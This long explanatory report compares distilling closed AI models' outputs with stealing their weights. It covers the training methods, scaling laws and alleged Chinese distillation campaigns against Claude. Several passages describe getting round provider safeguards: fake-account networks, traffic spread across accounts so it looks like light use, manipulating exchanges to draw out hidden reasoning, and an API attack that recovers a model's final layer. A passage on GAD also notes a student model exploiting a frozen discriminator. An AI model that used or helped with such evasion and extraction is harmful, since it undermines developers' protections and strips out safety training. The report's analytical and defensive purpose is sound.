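# Distillation of closed-model outputs as a substitute for stealing model weights

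## Stealing a model's weights and learning from its answers

Output distillation is the training of one AI model on text, grades or other outputs from a second model. Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of the file that holds a trained model, when the model's developer keeps that file private. A company that wants a rival model's capabilities might try either. Breaking into a data centre is very different from buying answers from a website, but both can give the company a better model than it could have built alone in the same time. In 2026 American policymakers have discussed the two together, often calling both "theft". Most writers shorten output distillation to "distillation", and call the model that supplies the outputs the teacher and the model that learns from them the student.

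### What weights are and where they come from

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. A program runs text through a fixed series of calculations with the weights and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The design of that series is the model's architecture. A token is a word or part of a word; RAND (2024), in a study of how developers could protect their weights, assumes about four tokens for every three words. To write an answer, the program picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculations. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture and enough computing power can do this without asking the developer.

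Training is the search for good values for the weights. In pretraining, the first stage and the one that uses the most text, the developer feeds the model trillions of words, including much of the public internet. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program adjusts the weights very slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Grammar, facts and a fair amount of programming all help predict the next token, so they end up in the weights.

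A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) partly fixes this. The developer collects prompts with good answers and repeats the training procedure on them, so that the model learns to imitate the answers. The procedure is the same whether the answers come from a hired expert, an older model from the same company, or a competitor's model. Text that a model has written or rewritten is called synthetic data, and the most common form of distillation today is SFT on synthetic data from somebody else's model.

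Reinforcement learning (RL) works without a good answer to copy. The developer sets a problem whose solution a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests, and lets the model make many attempts. The training program then adjusts the weights to make whatever the model did in the successful attempts more likely. The model learns from text it has just produced, which researchers call on-policy training. Much of that text is reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. Making so many attempts takes a lot of computing. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American developers now use more than half of their computing resources for RL and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024.

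### What a customer of a closed model receives

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, such as a cloud company. Customers use it through a chat application or an API, a programming interface that lets their own software send prompts and receive answers.

The customer receives much less than the model computed. For each token of the answer, the model computed a probability for every one of the many thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, but the customer receives the token that the service picked and few or none of the probabilities. Closed services also usually hide the reasoning trace or replace it with a summary. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, its users normally see final responses, summaries of the reasoning, and the model's interactions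 with tools. OpenAI considers the full traces especially valuable as training data because they can contain information that the final answer leaves out.

A paying customer can still collect a lot from the model's answers. An answer to a hard programming question is a worked example of what the model learned to do from its whole training process, including expensive RL. Each question saved with its answer is one example for an SFT dataset.

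### Two ways to get a coding model

Suppose that a developer sells a closed model that writes software better than any other, and that a rival wants one as good.

The rival's first option is to steal the weights. It has to get someone or something inside the developer's systems, and RAND lists 38 ways of doing all or part of this, from unpatched software and exposed passwords to bribed employees, compromised suppliers and an armed break-in. Then it has to get the file out. Helen Toner, who runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that today's leading models are several terabytes in size, which makes copying them "non-trivial but possible". Five terabytes take about eleven hours to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second line, and a security team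 may notice a transfer of that size.

If the theft succeeds, the rival needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to produce answers, according to RAND. It might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and producing answers takes a small fraction of the computing power used in training. The rival then has the same coding model, with the same faults and the same scores on every test, without needing the research team, the months of work or the training, which Toner estimates costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. It also has all the model's other capabilities, including any the developer never sold. Because it runs the model itself, it can read the reasoning traces and token probabilities in full. It can also train the model further on its own code, or train away the refusals. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing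 AI Algorithmic Insights* that access to weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them. The stolen file does not include the training data or give the rival access to the developer's later models.

Unlike weight theft, distillation requires the rival to already have a student model, either one it pretrained itself or an open-weight model. The rival collects programming tasks (bugs to fix, functions to write, a codebase to move from one language to another), sends them to the closed model through the API and stores the responses. It can run the returned code and discard whatever fails. SFT on the rest trains the student to solve such tasks more like the teacher does. The rival can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and use the grades as rewards in RL. When the teacher works with tools over many steps, the student can learn more from the record of those steps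 than from isolated answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of frontier developers, names this sort of coding as a target and says that those who distil it want the whole task-solving behaviour as well as the reasoning.

The rival ends up with a new model that has its own weights and writes code more like the teacher does, at least on tasks that resemble those in the dataset. According to the Frontier Model Forum, how close it gets depends in part on how many outputs the rival could obtain and how much computing power it has for training. There is no reason to expect the new model to match the teacher in chemistry or law, because the rival didn't ask the teacher about those subjects. The Forum also warns that a distilled coding model can keep strong abilities while learning little or nothing of the teacher's safety training.

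In the simplest case, the distiller doesn't break into anything. The model remains a black box to the distiller, a point Sokhansanj (2026) stresses in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* when arguing against the phrase "model theft". Customers who try to extract what the service hides may also do so from outside. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who tried to draw out protected reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the model, without compromising a database.

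### Distillation as ordinary practice

Developers routinely distil their own models. Google researchers developed the original technique in 2015, for image and speech recognition, to transfer a large model's knowledge to a smaller one that costs less to run. As a current example, Toner cites Gemini Flash, a series of fast, cheap models that Google distils from its larger Gemini models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds the example of the image-model company Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium model into smaller open-weight versions.

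Authorised distillation also often takes place between organisations. OpenAI offers tools that let business customers distil custom versions of its models, and the licences of some open-weight models allow anyone to train on the models' outputs. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used distillation in building its open model Olmo 3. Academics distil commercial models for research, and Toner reports that the field largely accepts this as long as they are not building a commercial competitor.

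Competitors also distill each other's models, with or without permission. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies" (quoted in Sokhansanj). Musk had a stake in the case, but he was admitting that his own company did it. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has called legitimate distillation a vital part of making open models, during an official campaign against illegitimate distillation.

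Definitions of "adversarial distillation" differ. OpenAI applies the term to any systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs to train or improve another. CNAS limits it to unauthorised access, at scale, to American systems on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under an adversary's jurisdiction. If xAI systematically trained on OpenAI's outputs without permission, that would meet OpenAI's definition but not CNAS's. The training step is the same in every case, so technical results about distillation apply whether or not it was authorised.

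Access to the teacher model affects how well distillation works. A company that distils its own model can use the token probabilities and even the inner activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing text. An outsider usually has only the text of the model's answers. The success of Gemini Flash therefore shows what a student can learn when its developer has full access to the teacher, and a rival with only API access should expect a weaker result.

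### Why the two are compared

Some features of model weights make them easier to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast weights, a discrete file that a company can keep on a few secured servers, with training know-how, which spreads through code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The file's size also makes copying easier to spot. By 2024, however, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It judged that adequate protection would require much more investment than developers were on course to make.

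Developers of closed models sell access to their models' answers, so they cannot keep the answers secret as they do the weights. CNAS says American companies have invested heavily in insider-threat programmes and cybersecurity measures to protect their weights, but distillation gets round these defences because it needs no access to the weights. CNAS sees other advantages for Chinese developers, whom Anthropic and OpenAI accuse of distilling their models at scale. The teacher model runs on American hardware, which spares the distillers' own scarce chips. Once one developer has absorbed a capability, others can distil it from that developer's model.

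The point about defences is hard to dispute, since securing the weights file doesn't stop a paying customer from saving the model's replies. RAND had put "model distillation" on its list of 38 attack vectors two years earlier, although most of the experts it consulted thought the feasibility of such AI-specific attacks very uncertain. But getting round a model's defences doesn't necessarily mean obtaining the model. Toner had told senators in April 2026, some weeks before CNAS published, that distillation works only as one part of a larger training process and cannot steal a model "wholesale", though it can let a developer speed up or skip certain phases. Among the things a frontier company has to protect (the models, the algorithms, the data and the hardware), she places distillation mainly under data.

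CNAS's description of training helps explain why skipping a phase can be so valuable. A student model that has been through SFT on strong answers solves more of the problems it is given in RL, so it has more successes to learn from and develops better strategies. Distillation therefore makes the student's own RL more productive but doesn't replace it, and on this point the two accounts are more compatible than their tone suggests.

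Toner and CNAS disagree about how much distillation helps. Toner finds the size of the boost to Chinese developers unclear from public information, and doubts that distillation is the main reason they keep up. CNAS answers such doubts by arguing that capable firms in a highly competitive market would be unlikely to go to so much trouble if distillation didn't help. This is a fair argument that distillation is worth its cost. But that cost is low compared with training a frontier model from scratch, so the argument doesn't show that the student model comes close to matching the teacher.

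Whether distillation can replace weight theft depends on how much of a teacher's capability a student recovers, and on how many outputs and how much computing that takes. It also depends on what the student misses because the service hides it, the developer has not released the model that has it, or a model acquires it only through its own trial and error. A rival that can distil might still gain from theft. Lohn (2026) gave one reason in testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April. Anthropic had not let outsiders such as China try its Mythos model, which had attracted much attention among cybersecurity specialists, so Lohn said China would have to steal it to learn what it could do.

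## How one model is trained on another's text

A developer that can see the teacher model's token probabilities can train the student model to copy them directly. A customer who gets only text has to train the student to imitate the teacher's answers, or find another way to give the student feedback on its own writing.

### Copying the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, the Google researchers behind the original technique, had full access to their teacher models. Their 2015 paper, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, points out that the probabilities a trained model assigns to wrong answers carry information. A model that recognises a photograph of a BMW assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". A student model trained on both probabilities learns something about what BMWs look like that it wouldn't learn from the label "BMW"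 alone.

A model first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each option $i$, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities. If a language model has three possible next tokens, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes these to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so the unlikely tokens count for more in training. Hinton and his co-authors needed a higher temperature because their teacher model often gave one answer almost all of the probability. The probabilities that showed which handwritten 2s look a bit like 3s were otherwise around one in a million, too small to affect the student much.

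The student computes its own probabilities $q_i$ at the same temperature, and the training program adjusts its weights to reduce this loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\,T^2 \sum_i p_i \log q_i \;-\; w \log q_{\text{correct}}$$

The first term is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second term compares the student's prediction with the true answer, when it is known, with the student's temperature set back to 1. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a low weight $w$ on this term. The factor $T^2$ keeps a higher temperature from shrinking the first term's effect on the student's weights.

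On a standard test of handwritten digits, a small network (the student) made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way, and a large one (the teacher) made 67. The student made only 74 when it also learned from the teacher's softened probabilities. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images, so it could learn about 3s only from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. After the researchers corrected the student's tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

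### Copying text

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, found a version that needs no probabilities at all. They were compressing translation models, which write a sentence one token at a time. One option was to apply the 2015 loss at every token. They also wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities for whole sentences, but there are far too many possible sentences to add up. So they kept one, the translation that the teacher rated as roughly the most probable, and trained the student on that:

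$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\hat{y} \mid s) = -\sum_j \log p(\hat{y}_j \mid s, \hat{y}_{<j})$$

Here $s$ is the source sentence (or, for a chatbot, the prompt), $\hat{y}$ is the teacher's output and $p$ is the student's probability. At each position in the teacher's output, training adjusts the student's weights to raise the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. This is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss.

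Students trained on whole sentences from the teacher translated English into German better than students trained on its token probabilities, and did about equally well from Thai into English. This is surprising because one sentence can represent very little of what the teacher might have written. In German-to-English translation, the chosen sentence accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's probability on average.

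An API customer usually can't ask for the teacher's most probable answer and receives a random sample instead. Kim and Rush point out that samples also work in principle, because the average loss over many samples equals the full sentence-level loss. The training objective is therefore the same, but samples give a much noisier estimate of it.

The three-token example shows how much noisier sampled text is than displayed probabilities. One query reveals all three probabilities (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) if the service displays them, but only one token if it returns just text. A distiller who repeats the query 100 times should see the rarest token about ten times, but the standard error of the estimated probability is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, so the estimate could easily be 0.07 or 0.13. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 900 queries for a single position in one answer. In practice, distillers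 ask many different questions once each and let the noise average out over the dataset, which is one reason they want so many answers.

### Why the student drifts

During SFT, the student predicts the next token of text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. Suppose each token the student writes has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being one the teacher never would have written. A 1,000-token answer then has a 63% chance of containing at least one such token. After that, the student is continuing a kind of text it rarely saw in training. For example, a teacher that seldom makes arithmetic mistakes provides few examples of how to recover from one. One error therefore makes the next more likely. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, call this exposure bias, and add that SFT shows the student only good answers, so it never learns which of its own habits to drop.

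The remedy is on-policy training, in which the student writes an answer and gets feedback on it. A developer with the teacher's token probabilities can use them to score every token the student wrote, but a customer who sees only text needs another source of feedback.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes generative adversarial distillation (GAD), a method that scores the student's answers with an extra model called a discriminator, which starts as a copy of the student. The student is first trained on the teacher's answers with supervised fine-tuning. After that, the student answers each prompt, and the discriminator scores both the student's answer and the teacher's. The discriminator trains to score the teacher's answer higher, with the loss $-\log\sigma(D_{\text{teacher}} - D_{\text{student}})$, where $D$ is a score and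 $\sigma$ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1. The student trains by reinforcement learning to raise its own score. Both models have to keep training. When the researchers froze the discriminator, the student learned to exploit it after about 300 training steps and began writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's.

Chen and colleagues doubted that such a complex method was necessary. Their method, SODA, collects one answer to each prompt from the student before any training and pairs it with the teacher's answer. After a short round of SFT, it trains the student to make the teacher's answers more probable and its own earlier answers less probable. SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, and training a student with 7 billion weights took about 4 hours instead of 40. Scores fell by one or two points when the researchers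 replaced the student's earlier answers with another model's answers or with deliberately bad ones.

SODA relies on the teacher's answer almost always being better than the student's. Chen and colleagues expect this to stop being true for students of around 72 billion weights or more, whose answers start to rival the teacher's. SODA therefore suits the maker of a small, cheap model better than a competitor whose model is close to the frontier.

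In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (September 2026), Cui, Zhu and colleagues traced a weakness in GAD to its discriminator. The student's RL compares several of its own answers to the same prompt, but the discriminator learns only to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. It can do that while giving all the student's answers nearly the same score, which leaves the student little to learn from. Their revision, GRGC, trains the discriminator to spread those scores out, then widens the larger differences before the student learns from them. They tested it on students of 1 to 3 billion weights, with GPT-5-Chat and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0 as teachers.

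The table shows one student model for each method, with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. A judge model writes its own answer to each prompt and grades both answers. The score is the student's share of the two grades, so 50 means the judge rated the student's answers as highly as its own.

| Method | Student | Judge | Before | SFT only | With the method | Teacher |
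|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAD | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 51.7 |
| SODA | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o | 46.9 | 49.7 | 51.8 | 51.7 |
| GRGC | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-72B | 45.8 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 51.2 |
| GRGC | Qwen2.5-3B | GPT-OSS-120B | 54.8 | 55.7 | 60.5 | 66.1 |

The test in the first two rows barely separates Qwen2.5-14B from its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, even before distillation, when the student scored 50.0, less than two points below the teacher. Those rows are therefore weak evidence that small open-weight models have overtaken GPT-5-Chat. The last two rows describe the same method, student and teacher, but GRGC closes 81% of the gap according to one judge and 51% according to the other. These scores are decent evidence that on-policy feedback improves on plain SFT, but they don't reliably show how close the student gets to the teacher.

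### The same methods on mathematics

Problems with definite answers show GAD's effect more clearly than chat does. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion weights, using GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, the model solved 24.2% of the problems before training and 27.5% after GAD, a very small gain given how well the method appears to work in chat.

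Their own method raised the figure to 65.0%. For each training problem, the student writes eight attempts. The teacher compares them with four of its own answers and writes a list of weighted criteria, such as whether the solution factorises an expression correctly. It then checks every attempt against every criterion without being told who wrote it. The weighted share of criteria that an attempt meets becomes its reward in RL. Two simpler methods that give each attempt a single overall score reached 62.5% and 61.6%, so having a capable model grade the student's own work seems to matter more than the list of criteria.

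Part of the gain may also have come from RL teaching the student to use abilities it already had. Qwen3-4B has a mode for reasoning at length, and these figures are for the model with that mode switched off.

Hong and colleagues also compared the methods using an open-weight teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose token probabilities they could see. The teacher scored 76.3%. The student reached 26.7% with SFT on the teacher's answers, 47.9% with standard on-policy training using the teacher's probabilities, and 63.3% with the text-only criteria. One explanation is that the teacher's probabilities are a poor indicator of whether an answer is right. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt, the criteria ranked the correct one higher about 90% of the time, while the teacher's probabilities did so only about 35% of the time. The teacher apparently assigned higher probability to fluent mistakes than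 to correct solutions in an unfamiliar style.

Hiding token probabilities may therefore protect a model less than one would expect, at least for problems like these. But this kind of training requires access to the teacher throughout, because the teacher must grade each new batch of attempts. SFT and SODA can run on answers that the distiller saved months ago, even if the developer has since closed the account.

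### When a teacher helps, and when a better one doesn't

All these experiments hold the teacher fixed or compare two or three. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, varied both sides systematically, with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. They studied pretraining, with students that learned from the teacher's full token probabilities on ordinary web text. Their measure was cross-entropy, the average of $-\log$ of the probability that a model gives to the token that really comes next. Lower is better. They found that this formula predicts the student's cross-entropy $L_S$ to within about 1%:

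$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$L_T$ is the teacher's cross-entropy, $N_S$ is the student's size and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the cross-entropy the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. The student's cross-entropy is the teacher's plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. The last bracket reduces the penalty as the student gets bigger or trains on more text, while the factors before it increase the penalty as the teacher gets better.

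A better teacher therefore lowers $L_T$ but raises the penalty. For a given student, the penalty eventually rises faster than $L_T$ falls, and a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The stronger teacher's probabilities follow patterns that the student cannot reproduce, and in every case that Busbridge and colleagues measured, the mismatch between the two models' probabilities grew as the teacher improved. The gap depends on how well each model learns, which is only partly a matter of size. A company with a small student might get better results from distilling a mid-range model than the best one on the market.

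Distillation beats ordinary pretraining only under two conditions. The teacher must already exist or have other uses, because training a teacher just to produce one student wastes computing power. The student's training budget must also be below a threshold, which is higher for bigger students, because ordinary pretraining always matches distillation given enough text and computing power.

A rival that buys API access meets the condition about the teacher model, because another company has already paid to train that model. The budget threshold suggests that distillation helps a developer less as its computing power grows. That inference is shaky for closed models, because an API customer gets text rather than full token probabilities and usually wants skills that developers add after pretraining.

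### Four uses for a teacher's outputs

Imitating answers and having the teacher grade attempts are two of the ways to use a stronger model. CNAS lists four, which enter training at different points:

- **New data.** The teacher writes tasks, scenarios and solutions, which the distiller can use at any stage from pretraining onwards.
- **Reasoning traces.** The distiller gets the teacher to write out its working and uses it in pretraining or SFT.
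- **Data cleaning.** The teacher picks out duplicates and junk before pretraining, or subtle errors of reasoning in an SFT dataset.
- **Grading.** The teacher judges the student's attempts, and its verdicts become rewards in RL. Checking a sum doesn't need a strong model, but checking that a whole codebase still works after translation into another programming language does.

Sequence-level distillation covers only the new data and the reasoning traces. A distiller who uses the teacher for cleaning or grading may produce a student that never trained on the teacher's writing, so a search of its training data for copied answers would find nothing. CNAS also warns that results for one use may not carry over to another, or even to harder versions of the same task. Grading solutions of 10,000 tokens probably helps a student by a different amount than grading solutions of 10 million.

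### Recovering the weights themselves

None of these methods gives the distiller the teacher's weights. Some researchers have tried to calculate a closed model's weights from its responses, with limited success on large language models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small, older OpenAI models, in a form mathematically equivalent to the original, using detailed numerical information that some commercial APIs then exposed. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they extracted only the layer's width, a single number. Earlier techniques that could recover whole networks worked on much smaller and simpler models and do not scale to commercial language models.

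Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

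## Collecting closed-model outputs at scale

A rival that wants to train on a closed model's answers needs a great many of them. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It says Chinese developers have collected Claude's answers anyway, mostly through networks of fake accounts, and that the largest collection contains more than 151 million exchanges, each roughly one request and its response. OpenAI, Google and the American government have made similar accusations, but nearly all the public figures come from Anthropic.

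### The accusations

The first prominent case concerned R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo 3, recalls in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting hidden reasoning traces out of OpenAI's API. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI complained about distillation in a letter to the House Select Committee on China, and Google published a threat report on the subject the same month.

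On 23 February, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese developers had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on coding and tool use. It said DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria to supply rewards for RL. DeepSeek also had Claude write alternatives to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship, Anthropic said.

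In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen models, of a larger campaign. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP, puts the campaign at over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

On 8 September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) had taken text from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

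Two days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven companies. It left out StepFun and added Xiaomi and SenseTime. The table shows the five for which Anthropic published a count.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Main use, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Reasoning traces for fine-tuning Qwen models |
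| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Answering Kimi customers, and training data |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Answering DeepSeek customers, and training data |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Mostly cleaning reasoning traces it had already collected |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Replaying its own customers' sessions to make training data |

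Alibaba's June and September counts cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The first averages about 640,000 exchanges a day and the second about 1.6 million. Either the collection sped up or Anthropic got better at recognising it. DeepSeek's increase is larger, with about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as in the whole campaign Anthropic reported in February.

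In the latest disclosure, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new safeguards had reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The figure is Anthropic's own and, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, measures reasoning tokens extracted, so it may be a poor guide to how many ordinary answers distillers still collect. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic also acknowledged that distillers spread their traffic across its own API, third-party cloud services and other developers' models. Some of the harvesting that stopped on Anthropic's platform may therefore have moved to other companies' platforms.

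### Resellers, relays and second-hand transcripts

Most of the collection that Anthropic describes went through resellers, known in the trade as transfer stations. A reseller opens many accounts under false identities, often with stolen payment cards, and sells access to people and companies that cannot buy it directly. When Anthropic bans one account, the reseller opens another. One network Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Many of those customers presumably just want to use Claude, and SCSP cautions that the presence of a relay doesn't prove that everyone using it is distilling.

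Spreading requests over many accounts makes them much harder to spot. At its peak, the alleged Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through some 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account. That is one every 100 seconds, day and night, which no human customer would keep up. Anthropic says Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts over ten days. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, which looks like light personal use.

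Those 300,000 requests came from Moonshot's customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded them to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic says DeepSeek did the same to selected customers who used its models through outside coding tools. Xiaomi allegedly answered its customers with its own model but saved the sessions and later ran them through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model partly to attract the sessions, since most of the replaying began as the trial was ending.

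Forwarding customers' requests to a closed model would make sense as a way to get good prompts. Lambert says in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that finding the prompts is now often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning dataset. Customers supply real tasks, with real code and documents attached, that a developer would otherwise have to invent. Their requests can also contain secrets. Anthropic says that requests forwarded by DeepSeek exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

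A company can also train on Claude's answers without sending Claude anything. Some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them, and Anthropic says SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors. It also says MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. Anthropic infers that this service exists to gather training data, because it offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none from China. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers bought conversations harder to stop than direct collection. They are also harder to count, because to Anthropic the original exchange looks like a customer asking a question. Anthropic published no count for SenseTime or MiniMax's reseller.

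### How much text, and at what price

An exchange might take 200 tokens for a question about grammar, or tens of thousands for one step in a long programming task. In February, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange because MiniMax and Moonshot had mostly wanted coding and tool use. On that assumption, 16 million exchanges contain 160 to 400 billion tokens.

The table extends the calculation to two other counts and adds a cost. The prices of $5 to $25 per million tokens are illustrative. Services usually charge less for text the customer sends than for text the model writes, so the true average price depends on the mix of the two.

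| Collection | Exchanges | Tokens | Cost at $5–25 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February disclosure | 150,000 | 1.5–3.75 billion | $7,500–$94,000 |
| All three companies, February disclosure | 16 million | 160–400 billion | $0.8–10 million |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion | $8–94 million |

For comparison, Olmo 3's SFT dataset contained 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought it would be very reasonable to build one ten times as large. The February total would therefore be enough for a serious fine-tuning effort if the text were of decent quality, but DeepSeek's share alone would be too small.

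The assumed length may be too high, however. When a model works through a task in many steps, the software usually resends the whole conversation at each step, so a long exchange consists largely of text from earlier exchanges. Claude's new output, which is what a distiller wants, could be a small fraction of the total. NSA, CISA and FBI refer only to billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, for all six companies and all American developers combined. The wording is loose, but it fits an average in the low thousands of tokens per exchange better than one of 25,000. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, the February collections would total 16 billion tokens, slightly less than Olmo 3's dataset.

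Some evidence also supports the larger totals. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks. Because Anthropic refused that traffic, the figure measures how much the networks tried to send rather than how much they received.

Even at the top of the range, the February collections would have cost about $10 million, well below the tens or hundreds of millions that Toner estimates for training a leading model. At full price, a collection the size of Alibaba's could cost nearly as much as a cheaper training run, but Alibaba probably paid less. The agencies say Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, and a subscription costs the same each month no matter how much its users ask. Resellers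 who pay with stolen cards or use stolen API credentials have even lower costs.

Buying answers also means the distiller doesn't have to use its own chips to generate them, and Lambert points out that access to a banned model is much easier to get than tens of thousands of smuggled processors. The distiller still has to train the student, and choosing which answers to train on is a separate research problem. Lambert notes that outputs from a particular teacher sometimes make a student worse, for reasons researchers often can't predict.

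### How far to trust the figures

SCSP stresses that nobody outside Anthropic has verified its counts. Anthropic says it attributed each of the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same operators. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also says it was already watching MiniMax's campaign before the student model was released. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If Anthropic's account is accurate, that shift is hard to explain as ordinary customers using Claude through a reseller.

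The shared networks make exact counts less certain. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. To count Alibaba's exchanges, it had to separate them from everyone else's, and it hasn't published enough for others to check how well it did so. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it argued in the February post that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. That doesn't show its counts are wrong, but it is a reason to want an outside audit.

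Even a correct count could mislead, because not every exchange becomes a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data, Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research software, and Moonshot and DeepSeek used it to serve customers. Lambert therefore looked at what each company could have done with its exchanges. He called DeepSeek's 150,000 too few to matter much to its next model, and guessed that a small team had run an experiment without most of the company knowing. That was a sensible reading of the February figure. The 12.1 million exchanges in July, if Anthropic has counted them correctly, are too many for a small experiment, although an unknown share only answered customers' questions.

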